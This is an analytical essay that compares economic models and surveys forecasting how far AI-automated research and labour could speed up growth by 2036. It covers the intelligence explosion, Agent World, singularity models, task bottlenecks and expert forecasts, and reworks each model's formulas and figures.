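In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI able to replace human researchers would probably bring a century of technological progress in less than ten years. If the century after 1925 had gone by at that speed, the first atomic bomb test would have come about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission. People would still have thought and negotiated at their normal speed, so it would have been like living through the real century while awake for only 1 hour and 40 minutes a day.

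The decade they forecast starts when AI reaches parity with human researchers, meaning that AI systems together can do almost all the thinking that research requires and contribute as much as people do. They expect parity within 20 years and think it could well come much sooner.

They measure AI research effort by the number of remote human researchers who would contribute as much. The table shows how many times larger they expect each input to become every year.

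| Input | Trend in early 2025 | After parity, conservative | After parity, aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power for training | 4.5 | No growth | 2 |
| Efficiency of training algorithms | 3 | 2.5 | 5 |
| Computing power for running models | 2.5 | 2 | 2.5 |
| AI research effort | 25 | 5 | 25 |

On the 2025 trend, the first two inputs multiply to 13.5, which MacAskill and Moorhouse round down to 10. They assume that this progress goes entirely into reducing the computing power needed to run a model of fixed ability, so the same computers can run ten times as many copies. With 2.5 times as much computing power, the number of copies rises 25-fold. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year.

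Falling prices support the tenfold figure. In late 2022 GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens, and by early 2025 a better model cost about $0.04. But a footnote in the paper gives a less favourable rule, under which halving the cost of running a model takes four times as much effective training. Ten times the training would then cut the cost only 3.2-fold, and the number of copies would grow 8-fold a year. That is still faster than the paper's conservative scenario, which has no growth in training runs and no self-sustaining acceleration.

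### Reworking the calculation

MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for two kinds of diminishing returns. Researchers who work at the same time duplicate one another's work, and each advance leaves harder problems behind. Their formula combines the two:

growth rate of technology = constant × effort^0.75 ÷ technology^2.4

With 100 times as much research effort, technology grows about 32 times as fast. Once technology has doubled, the same effort produces growth that is 81% slower. That slowdown follows from an exponent of 2.4, which comes from Bloom and colleagues' estimates for the US economy.

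If effort grows by 4% a year, technology settles at growth of 0.75 × 4% ÷ 2.4 = 1.25% a year. A century at that rate multiplies technology, which they measure by TFP, about 3.5-fold. The question is how fast effort must grow to achieve this in ten years. If technology starts at 1 and effort grows at a continuous rate g, then after T years

technology^2.4 = 1 + 0.03 × (e^(0.75gT) − 1) ÷ (0.75g)

If research effort doubles every year, g is 0.69. After ten years the right-hand side is 11.4, so technology has risen 2.76-fold, which would take 81 years at the ordinary growth rate. Achieving a full century of progress in the decade requires effort to grow 2.2-fold a year, or about 2,700-fold in total. MacAskill and Moorhouse put the requirement slightly lower, at about one doubling a year. In their conservative scenario, effort grows fivefold a year, and the formula gives about 280 years of progress,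 close to their figure of more than 300.

These gaps don't affect their conclusion, because effort that grows fivefold every year grows nearly 10 million-fold in ten years. If the formula is right and AI reaches parity, effort could grow much more slowly than they expect and still produce a century of progress.

### How the inputs look in 2026

The growth rates that MacAskill and Moorhouse used have held up well. In 2026, Cunningham and colleagues still put annual growth at threefold for algorithmic efficiency and four- to fivefold for training computing power. MacAskill and Moorhouse also relied on METR's early finding that time horizons doubled every seven months, and expected AI to do many month-long tasks within three to six years. METR's later figures show faster growth since 2024.

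How close AI is to parity is much less clear. Measured by running time alone, OpenAI's agents already do about three times as much work as its research staff. But they still often need help with longer tasks, so running time is a poor measure of research effort. Nobody has published a good estimate of how many researchers today's AI is equivalent to.

### Experiments and equipment

MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that besides thinking, research needs physical work and laboratory equipment, and that some experiments can only be done after others. To allow for this, they give thinking a weight of 0.7 in research effort and physical inputs a weight of 0.3, based on the share of research spending that goes to labour. They conclude that a century of progress in a decade might require 10,000 times as much thinking.

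That figure is too low if thinking grows steadily and physical inputs don't grow at all. The formula then requires an 82,000-fold rise, which is still far below the 10 million-fold rise that fivefold growth each year would produce over a decade. At that growth rate, the decade would bring about 170 years of progress instead of 280.

The starting date matters even more for a forecast to 2036. The table shows how many years of ordinary progress the formula produces between parity and the start of 2036 if thinking grows fivefold a year.

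| Parity at the start of | Thinking is the only input | Physical inputs stay fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 199 years | 115 years |
| 2030 | 119 years | 63 years |
| 2032 | 47 years | 23 years |
| 2034 | 8 years | 5 years |

Most of the progress comes late in the forecast period, so a delay of a few years pushes nearly all of it past the end. Extra research effort could also take several years to produce better technology.

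With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, enough thinking can also make up for any shortage of equipment, which is not possible in weak-link models. In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse try a more pessimistic formula, in which growth rises only with the logarithm of effort. A 10 million-fold rise in effort then makes progress about 13 times as fast, and they concede that their case "no longer seems clear". But effort reaches that level only at the end of the decade, so progress averages about seven times as fast over the ten years, which amounts to about 70 years of progress. The formula also leaves out the growing difficulty of research. Including it, with the exponent of 2.4, reduces the total to fewer than 40 years.

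They still think a century in a decade is more likely than not. They argue that theoretical fields could advance so fast that the average pace of progress rises tenfold even if medicine doesn't advance. This is a weak reply for a forecast of living standards because, as they note, a field that becomes much more productive can shrink as a share of the economy, and a century of progress in mathematics would not cure any diseases.

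Their argument about experiments is stronger. If laboratory time were scarce but thinking abundant, researchers could spend the equivalent of millions of years of work choosing the most useful experiments and analysing the results. Simulations could replace some experiments, and AI could direct people and later robots to run more of them.

Robots could spread quickly once they worked well. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine a $100,000 robot that does a job paying $50,000 a year. Because it works nearly around the clock, it does about five times as much as a person, or work worth $250,000 a year. After $25,000 in running costs, it pays for itself in less than six months. But the calculation applies only to robots that can do the whole job, and MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the dexterity of today's general-purpose robots to that of an extremely drunk person.

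### Tool World and Agent World

*Quantifying AI’s Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), written for the American research organisation RAND, compares two extreme futures. In Tool World, AI only assists people. In Agent World, AI agents do every kind of work without supervision and at least as well as people, and firms can create more agents by buying computing power.

In both worlds, output depends on equipment, labour and technology, and research improves technology. AI tools make each human researcher 1.1 to 1.9 times as productive. In Agent World, agents also count as extra workers and extra researchers:

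labour = people + (number of agents × productivity of an agent relative to a person)

Research effort follows the same rule, with human researchers in place of all workers. The number of agents depends on the stock of computing equipment and, from some year between 2026 and 2030, can also grow faster as computing gets cheaper. The human population grows by less than 1% a year, so it soon limits Tool World but not Agent World.

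Sytsma ran 1,000 simulations of each world from 2025 to 2045 and drew each uncertain value at random from a range. For example, an agent could do the work of 1 to 10 people in ordinary jobs and 1 to 20 in research, and society could spend 0.3% to 10% of GDP on computing equipment. He calls several of these ranges highly speculative.

| | Mean growth per year | Median growth per year | Mean GDP in 2045 (Tool World = 1) |
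|---|---|---|---|
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.00 |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.55 |

Agent World grew faster than Tool World by 3.8 percentage points a year on average and 2.6 points at the median. The average is higher because Agent World's growth couldn't fall far below Tool World's but could rise far above it. Agent World did worse in about 2% of simulations, and then by only about 0.1 points a year. In some others, it grew more than 10 points a year faster, and its economy in 2045 was several orders of magnitude larger than Tool World's.

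Compounding magnifies this effect on the size of the economy. Suppose three simulations end with Agent World 1.2, 1.6 and 8 times as large as Tool World. The mean is 3.6, although two of the three are far below it. In Sytsma's results, compounding the median growth rates over 20 years makes Agent World only about 1.65 times as large, which is a better guide to a typical simulation than the headline figure of 3.6.

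The gains also come late for a forecast to 2036. In most simulations, Agent World begins to pull away within 10 to 15 years, or between 2035 and 2040.

### Why partial adoption gains so little

Sytsma also grouped the simulations by the share of researchers who were agents. If agents made up less than a quarter, growth hardly improved. If they made up 90% or more, annual growth by 2045 was at least 25 percentage points higher than in Tool World, though elsewhere in his report he puts the difference at 15 or 30 points. He concludes that partial adoption may capture only a small part of the benefit.

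Arithmetic explains much of this threshold, so nothing special has to happen at 90%. If the number of human researchers stays the same and each agent does as much as one person, total research effort is multiplied by 2 when agents have a 50% share, by 10 at 90%, and by 100 at 99%. Going from 10% to 50% multiplies effort by 1.8, while going from 50% to 90% multiplies it by 5. The group above 90% also contains every simulation in which agents became extremely numerous, so its average is bound to be high.

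Sytsma's explanation is that research gets harder as knowledge grows, and only a very large number of agents can overcome this. But his figures for the top group are hard to reconcile. Technology reaches about four times its initial level by 2045, which would require average growth of 7% a year, yet TFP growth ends at only 1.4 times its initial rate of about 0.9% a year. Much of the extra output may come from billions of agents doing ordinary work rather than from new ideas.

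The model has only one research sector, so it can't show what would happen if agents did 95% of the research in software and none in medicine. Uneven automation of this kind is the most likely outcome on the evidence so far.

### How these agents differ from today's assistants

An agent in Agent World raises growth because it replaces a whole worker and is easy to copy. It doesn't have to notice unspoken needs, so it may not be proactive in the Nirghins' sense. An assistant that foresees a meeting and prepares slides for someone to check belongs in Tool World, even though nobody asked for the slides.

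It still matters that agents can start work without being asked, because agents that wait for instructions can't greatly outnumber the people instructing them. Similarly, if checking each agent's work takes a tenth of one person's time, agents can outnumber people by at most ten to one, however cheap computing becomes. Agent World therefore requires proactive AI whose work people don't need to check, and today's assistants are not reliable enough for that.

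Tool World is the closer match to the systems of 2026. AI adds 0.2 points a year to its growth, which is probably too low because the model assumes that AI tools help only researchers and save no time in offices or factories. Adding Aghion and Bunel's middle estimate for such savings, about 0.7 points a year, would close roughly a quarter of the median gap between the two worlds.

Sytsma presents the two worlds as boundaries, not predictions. His model assumes that agents are safe, displaced workers move smoothly to other work, and no political backlash slows adoption. Two months later, in *The Dynamics Behind Artificial Intelligence's Impact on Productivity Growth* (2025), he wrote that AI's effects may take time to play out, as those of electricity and the internet did.

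### A model in which growth becomes infinite

Economists often use "explosive growth" to mean growth at least ten times as fast as today's. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) uses it for growth whose rate keeps rising. The paper's model has several research sectors, and progress in one makes research in the others more productive.

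An invented example with two sectors shows how such links can matter. Suppose a 1% improvement in software leads to further improvements of 0.8% in software and 0.3% in chips, and a 1% improvement in chips leads to 0.6% in chips and 0.4% in software. In either sector alone, each round of improvement would be smaller than the last and progress would fade, but the links between the two sectors prevent this. If both start with an improvement of 1%, the next round brings 1.2% in software and 0.9% in chips, and the following round brings 1.32% and 0.9%. A forecaster who studied each sector separately would wrongly conclude that the acceleration must die out.

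Davidson and colleagues add an economic loop, in which higher output funds more research. Growth becomes explosive if the technological and economic loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. Cunningham and colleagues put the strength of the loop within AI research at about 0.6, but their calibration leaves out these links to the rest of the economy. Even if the AI research loop is too weak to sustain an acceleration alone, it could still contribute to one.

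Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives rough odds that each of three feedback loops could sustain an acceleration without help from the others: 50% for better software, 65% for better chip technology and 80% for producing more chips. The chip production loop would probably start slowly, though, since MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that power plants and high-tech factories take one to three years to build.

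In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues automate all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. The simulation reaches a singularity, a point at which output becomes infinite, within six years.

This can happen in a finite time because each doubling takes less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes three years, the second 18 months, the third nine months and so on, infinitely many doublings fit into six years. Output is 8 times its initial level after five years and three months, and it passes 1,000 times that level about two days before the six years are up.

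Output can't become infinite, so the model must stop describing the economy at some point before the singularity. Energy, materials or the time it takes to build things would slow growth, and the result doesn't show whether this would happen at twice today's output or a thousand times. The predicted date of the singularity is also unreliable, because if a feedback loop is only slightly stronger than diminishing returns, a small error in estimating either can move the date by decades or remove the singularity altogether.

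Forecasters can still learn from such a model what to measure, namely how much progress in one sector speeds up research in another. The model also suggests that partial realisation could matter a great deal if software research is fully automated, even with very little automation elsewhere. This is more encouraging than Sytsma's threshold, but full automation of software research is a very demanding condition, which even Anthropic had not met by August 2026. If companies met it at the start of 2030 and the simulation's other assumptions held, the six years would end at the start of 2036.

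### Computing power, experiments and the speed of automation

The three forecasts differ mainly in how quickly they allow AI labour to grow and how much they let physical work hold it back.

| | Computing supply | Experiments | Automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacAskill and Moorhouse | Power for running AI doubles each year after parity, even in the conservative scenario | Physical inputs have a weight of 30%, but enough thinking can make up for them | Starts from parity in nearly all the thinking that research requires |
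| Sytsma | Depends on investment; prices fall by 15% a year | No separate limit | Agents can replace any worker from the start and multiply faster from 2026–2030 |
| Davidson and colleagues | Higher output pays for more research | Bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough | Complete in software research, 5% elsewhere |

Sytsma is by far the most cautious about computing. At his prices, the same money buys about 18% more computing each year, and even his most favourable assumption about agents' efficiency adds only another 18%. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's forecast, the cost of running a given model falls tenfold a year. Sytsma also assumes that one agent needs between 100 and 100,000 petaFLOP-days of computing (a petaFLOP-day is a million billion calculations a second for a whole day). That is at least 400 times his benchmark for a working human brain,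 which is about a quarter of a petaFLOP-day per day. In his simulations, the number of agents that a unit of computing can support affects the growth gap more than any other value.

On the other hand, he is much less cautious about research getting harder. In his printed formula, doubling the level of technology slows the growth from the same research effort by 32%, compared with 81% in MacAskill and Moorhouse's formula. Agent World would grow far faster than 5.8% a year if he used their growth in AI labour, and more slowly if he kept his slow growth in computing but used their stronger diminishing returns. The three results therefore don't independently confirm that AI will speed up growth by a particular amount.

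None of these forecasts includes a realistic account of how automation would spread through laboratories, hospitals and factories. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't overturn their result if AI takes over new tasks fast enough, but a forecaster needs to know whether it can. By the formula for one slow step, making 5% of a field's work instantaneous would speed up the field by only about 5%. To speed up biology and medicine greatly, automation would have to cover well over 5% of their work before 2036.

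An experiment could test how far extra thinking can replace physical work. A research funder would use agents to give randomly chosen laboratories 100 times as much research thinking without adding equipment, and independent experts would count the findings that other teams confirmed. These laboratories would progress about 32 times as fast under MacAskill and Moorhouse's basic formula, 11 times as fast with their allowance for physical inputs, and 4.5 times as fast under the logarithmic formula. A result near 4.5 would make a century of progress in a decade unlikely, even if AI matched human researchers tomorrow.

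## Forecasts that start from bottlenecks

Forecasters who expect explosive growth usually assume that a huge supply of AI research can make up, at least partly, for whatever doesn't speed up. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, assume it mostly can't. AI speeds up research in their model too, but if automation continues as it has since 1950, growth in 2036 is barely higher than it is now.

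### Tasks that can't replace one another

In the model, the economy's output requires a fixed set of tasks. A machine can fully replace a person at a given task, and firms use whichever costs less. Machines improve faster than people, so firms switch one task after another to machines, which Jones and Tonetti call automation. But doing more of one task makes up only poorly for doing less of another. The elasticity of substitution measures how well one task can make up for another.

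Suppose a restaurant spends half its budget on cooking and half on serving. If cooking becomes 10% cheaper relative to serving, and the restaurant responds by using about 3% more cooking for each hour of serving, the elasticity is 0.3. Now suppose new ovens give it ten times as much cooking with the same waiters. If cooking, serving and output all start at 1 and σ is the elasticity, then

output = (½ × cooking^ρ + ½ × serving^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

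| Elasticity | Output with ten times the cooking | Output with unlimited cooking |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.34 | 1.35 |
| 0.5 | 1.82 | 2.00 |
| 1 (limiting case) | 3.16 | Unlimited |
| 2 | 4.33 | Unlimited |

When the elasticity is below 1, ρ is negative, so the cooking term shrinks towards zero as cooking becomes plentiful. The serving term stays the same and sets a ceiling on output. At an elasticity of 0.3, a tenfold increase in cooking raises output almost to that ceiling.

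Jones and Tonetti use an elasticity between tasks of 0.3. Studies of how easily capital replaces labour give values between about 0.3 and 0.7, but these should overstate the elasticity between tasks, because firms in those studies could also change which tasks they automated. Spending on computers is another way to check whether the elasticity is below 1. If it is, people spend a smaller share of their income on something when it gets cheaper, even though they use more of it. A chip holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of US business income that goes to computers has fallen from 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. The share rose from 3.7% to 4.3% during the late 1990s, so new uses can outweigh falling prices for a few years. If spending on AI kept taking a larger share of income as AI got cheaper, that would be evidence against a low elasticity.

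### What unlimited software would be worth

The same reasoning gives a formula for an extreme case in which machines become infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else changes. Let s be the share of all costs that those tasks account for.

1. In the model, a task's share of costs equals its share of the sum inside the brackets of the output formula. The chosen tasks therefore make up s of that sum, and the rest make up 1 − s.
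2. When output from the chosen tasks becomes infinite, their part of the sum falls to zero. The sum is now 1 − s times its old value.
3. Output is the sum raised to the power 1/ρ, so output changes by a factor of (1 − s)^(1/ρ). Written with σ, this is

gain in output = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

At an elasticity of 0.5, the exponent is 1, so the gain is 1/(1 − s), the same ceiling as in Amdahl's law. The table gives the factor by which output rises.

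| Tasks that become unlimited | Share of costs | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 2% | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| All cognitive work | 33% | 1.19 | 1.50 | 3.38 |
| Nearly everything | 95% | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

Unlimited free software would make the country only about 2% richer if the elasticity of substitution is 0.5. Jones and Tonetti assume that cognitive work accounts for half of labour income, or a third of GDP. With their elasticity of 0.3, making that work infinitely productive raises output by 19%, though they give the figure as 18%. Conversable Economist reports the same 19% gain from Jones's summer 2026 essay, but for half of all inputs instead of a third. The formula gives that result if the elasticity is 0.2.

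Spread over ten years, a gain of 19% would nearly double annual growth, from 2% to about 3.8%. The calculation also assumes that everyone who used to do the cognitive work stays idle. If they all moved to the remaining human tasks and were equally good at them, twice as many people would be doing those tasks, and the same model would give a gain of 48%. But many lawyers, for example, would be poor electricians, so the true gain is probably between 19% and 48%.

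The order of automation matters too, especially for proactive AI. If the task of noticing what needs doing and assigning it accounts for 5% of costs, making it unlimited today raises output by about 2%. If machines already had unlimited output in 90% of the economy, and this task made up half of the remaining 10%, automating it would raise output by 35%. A proactive system could therefore add little to growth at first and much more once other kinds of AI had automated most other work.

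### How much past growth came from automation

Jones and Tonetti base their forecast on a study of US growth since 1950. They divide TFP growth into two parts:

TFP growth = improvement in people and other sources + capital's share of income × machines' lead

Machines' lead is how much faster machines improve at their tasks than people do at theirs. For private business between 1950 and 2023, the figures are roughly 1.2% = −0.1% + 0.35 × 3.6%, where 1.2% is measured progress, −0.1% is people's improvement at their tasks, 0.35 is the weight on machines' tasks, and 3.6% is machines' lead. Nearly all measured progress therefore came from better machines. If firms tended to automate the tasks with the highest labour costs first, people's improvement was at most −0.1% and machines' lead was at least 3.6 points.

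Whether the gains count as the result of automation depends on whether the term covers only the switch from worker to machine or also the machine's later improvement. A factory that replaces a welder who costs $20 an hour with a robot that costs the same saves nothing on the day of the switch. The gains come later, because the robot keeps getting better or cheaper and the welder would not have.

Jones and Tonetti also ask what would have happened if firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 while machines kept improving at the tasks they already did. TFP growth up to 2023 would have been at least 87% lower. Machines would have become so productive at those few tasks that improving them further added almost nothing, and people, whose productivity grows slowly, would have done the rest. The loss is smaller in single industries, where automation is mostly assumed to stop later. Stopping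 in 1987 would have reduced TFP growth up to 2017 by 57% in car manufacturing, 50% in both retail and software, and 20% in computer manufacturing.

The weakest part of this history is when each task was automated. No agency records this, so Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to estimate it. They asked it to list at least 100 essential tasks for each industry that existed in 1950 and that people could in principle do. It then estimated how far firms had automated each task at roughly ten-year intervals. By these estimates, machines did a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. On average, they took over 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year.

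If the true rate was half that, the main finding no longer follows. The lower limit on machines' lead falls from 3.6 points to 0.1, and better-trained people, better organisation and other sources could account for 1.1 of the 1.2 points of TFP growth. In their January draft, Jones and Tonetti called the ChatGPT estimates the key "weak link" in their results. They plan to repeat the exercise many times, which would show whether ChatGPT's answers are consistent but not whether they are right.

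The estimates also changed between versions. The January draft attributed essentially all TFP growth since 1950 to automation, and the March draft attributed 87%. A summary of their February talk, Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), puts automation's share of economic growth at around half.

### Two simulations

For their forecast, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model, which creates a feedback loop. Part of each year's output pays for research. New ideas make machines much better and people slightly better, so firms automate more tasks, in research as well as in production. Output then rises and pays for more research. The model also includes diminishing returns, using values from Bloom and colleagues.

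One simulation treats AI as a continuation of automation since 1950. Another assumes that machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they did in computer manufacturing, where their lead was 9.5 points a year instead of 3.6. The March draft is marked preliminary, and Charles Jones showed newer results in May. The table gives growth in income per person from both. The 2036 values are estimates from neighbouring points on the graphs.

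| Simulation | Growth at start (2020) | Growth in 2036 | Growth in 2040 | Income in 2040 (steady 2% growth = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past patterns, March | 2.0% | about 2.2% | 2.2% | 1.03 |
| Past patterns, May | 2.0% | about 2.2% | 2.3% | 1.04 |
| Like computers, March | 4.2% | about 8% | 9.6% | 2.4 |
| Like computers, May | 4.7% | about 10% | 13.0% | 3.2 |

If AI continues past patterns, growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075, according to the text of the March draft, although one of its graphs seems to show growth reaching that rate around 2060. Income in 2036 would be 2% or 3% higher than if growth had stayed at 2%. Few people would notice the difference, and economists might not be able to measure it.

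In the simulation based on computers, growth passes 6% by 2030, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Its dates are already wrong, because it starts in 2020 with growth of more than 4%, while US output per hour has grown by about 2.2% a year since 2019. If the rapid improvement began in 2026 instead, 2036 would look like the simulation's 2030, with growth of 6% to 7% and income 1.4 to 1.5 times as high as on the 2% path. That would be 27 to 30 years of ordinary progress in ten years, compared with less than eleven years of progress in the simulation based on past patterns.

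Jones and Tonetti also compare a future in which machines eventually do every task with one in which a few per cent of tasks always need people. Their examples of tasks likely to stay human for decades include rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class. If some tasks always need people, growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which they assume people improve. But if automation follows past patterns, the two futures are indistinguishable for the next 75 years, so a forecast for 2036 doesn't depend on whether any task is permanently human.

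### Is AI a different kind of machine?

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, argues that this model is unlikely to change AI researchers' minds. He was responding to the January draft, which did not yet include the simulation based on computers. He sees nothing in the model that is specific to AI, since a growth economist of ten years ago would have recognised all its parts. People who think the last few years of AI progress broke with history won't be persuaded by a projection based on history. Economists, meanwhile, see large claims about growth that don't account for essential tasks AI can't do.

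The model assumes that each new idea improves machines at every task in fixed proportions. Coey suggests revising this, among other changes, because companies would have strong reasons to aim research at whichever task was holding them back. This is a good point, but firms had similar reasons before AI. Rising wages made human tasks expensive throughout the period, yet the automation rate in private business stayed near 2% a year and slowed slightly after 2000. Coey's change would matter most if AI made a chosen problem easier to solve, as well as more profitable.

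He also points out that the model has only one stock of ideas, so better AI can't speed up AI research before it speeds up everything else. The model therefore can't represent the case that Davidson and colleagues simulate, in which software research is fully automated and other fields are hardly automated at all. If AI helps scientists combine earlier findings, each advance may also use up fewer of the easy ideas than in the past.

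Another suggestion is to add digital workers, which companies could multiply much faster than the human population grows. Machines in the model can already fully replace people at a task, so adding digital workers would change the forecast mainly if they could do tasks that other machines can't, or if their numbers grew faster than ordinary capital. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats efficiency improvements in AI research as a kind of population growth. Without these improvements, the number of automated researchers stays fixed, and making each one more capable cannot sustain exponential growth.

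Coey's last change would let AI make people better at the tasks they keep. Jones and Tonetti assume that a better computer doesn't improve a worker's performance on a task the worker does alone. They chose 0.5% a year for human improvement by introspection, guided by the low historical figures. Electricians and teachers might improve by 2% a year if AI tutored or advised them. Then even an economy where some tasks always stay human would settle at about today's growth rate instead of a quarter of it. Coey admits that proposing changes is far easier than building a model that includes them, and he doesn't estimate how much any of his changes would add.

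McCluskey, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, mostly accepts the model but disputes its inputs. He expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest simulation. He thinks robots will match a typical person at general physical work around 2030, and that machines will by then outperform people at every task growth requires. He adds that the historical data stop between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from AI that can learn many kinds of task.

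His evidence for such an early date is thin. He relies on METR's time horizons and other benchmarks, which mostly cover work on a computer, and assumes that physical work will follow the same pattern. He thinks robot software now mainly needs more data and computing power, and that the remaining hardware problems are ordinary engineering. Even if he is right about both, robots may not become cheap and reliable enough to replace most manual workers within four years.

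McCluskey also says the elasticity stops mattering once no bottleneck is human. This is true in the model, which contains only people and machines. But he expects energy to limit growth in the real economy after 2030, and if the elasticity is low, scarce energy would hold back output just as scarce labour does. Scarce land or raw materials could do the same.

Human checking could also be the last bottleneck. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that even if AI does 99% of the work, people must still oversee the remaining 1%, which prevents runaway growth. By Jones and Tonetti's formula, unlimited output in 99% of the economy would still raise total output about sevenfold, so growth over the decade could be extraordinary even with this limit. The limit may also be temporary, since some software companies already let AI review much of their code.

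### How fast machines take over human tasks

Davidson and colleagues' finding that fast enough automation overcomes bottlenecks is consistent with Jones and Tonetti's simulation based on computers, in which growth also explodes. Jones's summary in May was that growth could explode, "but slowly". Even when machines everywhere improve as fast as computers did, the explosion takes about 40 years, because people still do the last few tasks for a long time.

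Jones gives two examples of such delays. Self-driving cars are still spreading more than twenty years after robot cars completed a desert race in 2005. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, yet there are now more of them and they earn more, because reading scans is only part of their job. Jones still expects AI to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020. But he thinks growth will speed up substantially only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links.

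The two sides therefore differ mainly over the automation rate, the share of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. Jones and Tonetti give an approximate rule for the strength of the feedback between automation and research:

strength = (0.5% + 1.43 × automation rate) / 3%

The 0.5% is the yearly improvement in people, 1.43 is 1/(1 − σ), and 3% is the growth rate of total output. If no tasks are permanently human, growth explodes when the strength is above 1, which happens when the automation rate is above 1.75%. The historical rate of 1.7% is just below that threshold, so a small error in ChatGPT's dates could change the long-run prediction from steady growth to explosion. The error would make little difference by 2036, because growth changes very slowly when the strength is close to 1. At 4%, the automation rate in the simulation based on computers, the strength is about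 2.

McCluskey's forecast requires much faster automation. If people still did only 1% of tasks by 2030, compared with 19% in 2023, machines would have to take over about a third of the remaining tasks every year, nearly twenty times the historical rate. This scenario lies far outside the two simulations that Jones and Tonetti describe as extremes, though computer manufacturing before 2017 doesn't set an upper limit on what AI can do.

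Researchers could measure the rate before 2036. They could list 1,000 essential tasks that people did in 2026, including physical ones, and have independent observers check each year which ones firms complete without people. After three years, machines would have taken over about 50 tasks at the historical rate, 110 at the computer industry's rate and 700 at McCluskey's. Tasks where AI only assists would not count, but observers should also record whether people had become faster at them, since Jones and Tonetti assume that people hardly improve at such tasks.

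The private business average covers too many industries to show where any change begins. In ChatGPT's estimates, the automation rate for software has risen substantially, while retail still automates less than 2% of its remaining human tasks each year. If the rate rose only in software, the formula for unlimited tasks would apply, and GDP would gain a few per cent at most. A rise in construction, care and retail as well would be much stronger evidence that growth in 2036 could be closer to 6% than to 2%.

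## What economists, AI experts and forecasters expect

Jones and Tonetti's forecast for 2036 depends on how fast machines take over human tasks. No model can supply that rate, so forecasters have to judge it. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) collected such judgements between October 2025 and February 2026 from 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the US public. About half of the AI experts worked at AI companies and half in policy research. Superforecasters are people who have been unusually accurate in forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions.

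Everyone first gave an overall forecast of US growth that allowed for whatever they thought AI would do, then a separate forecast for each of three scenarios.

### Three versions of 2030

The scenarios describe what AI can do as cheaply and reliably as a person by the end of 2030, but not how many people use it. The table combines the survey's descriptions with those in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary by the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the survey.

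| Scenario | Assigned work | Work closer to proactive AI | Economists' average probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Does half of the freelance coding jobs that take a person a day | Tops up an online grocery cart | 39% |
| Moderate | Does nearly all freelance coding jobs that take five days | Runs semi-autonomous laboratories and manages complex business roles | 47% |
| Rapid | Outperforms every freelance software engineer | Runs a business as well as a competent chief executive and finishes years of research in months or days | 14% |

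Karger and colleagues did not ask about proactive AI by name, but their rapid scenario requires something close to fully proactive AI, because an AI working as a chief executive would have to notice problems that nobody has pointed out. In the moderate scenario, AI is only partly proactive, since it could choose a laboratory's next experiment but people would still set the goals.

Each scenario also includes robots. In the moderate one, they wash dishes as fast as people do, and in the rapid one, they can help in any home or factory. Respondents who expected software to become highly capable but robots to remain clumsy had to pick the closest scenario.

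The other groups gave similar probabilities. Superforecasters gave the rapid scenario a 13% chance, AI experts 16% and the public 18%. Only superforecasters considered the slow scenario the most likely, giving it 45%.

### The growth forecasts

The table gives each group's median forecast of annual GDP growth. The 2030 columns are averages for 2025–2029, and the 2050 columns are averages for 2045–2049.

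| Group | 2030, overall | 2030, rapid | 2050, overall | 2050, rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

These rates are for the whole economy, so they include the effect of population growth. If the population grew by 0.5% a year, GDP growth of 2.5% would mean about 2% per person, the usual American rate since 1870.

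The economists' growth forecast is still more optimistic than most. Of nine official and private forecasts for 2025–2029, eight are between 1.9% and 2.1%. The two available for the late 2040s are lower, at 1.3% and 1.6%, because an ageing population will slow growth. AI explains only some of the difference between these and the economists' forecast, since the economists expect 2.0% growth in the late 2040s even in the slow scenario.

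Economists expect total factor productivity (TFP) to grow by 1.2% a year up to 2030 and 1.5% by 2050, compared with a recent rate of about 1.0%. If AI progress is rapid, they expect 2.0% and 2.5%. The other groups' forecasts are within 0.5 percentage points of these. Information technology added about 0.65 points a year to TFP growth in the late 1990s. Economists expect a smaller boost than that by 2030, or a larger one if AI progress is rapid.

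If growth stayed at the economists' rapid rate of 3.3% for ten years, the economy would end up 8% larger than if it grew at the ordinary rate of 2.5%. It would grow about as much in those ten years as it ordinarily would in thirteen, far less than a century's worth of growth.

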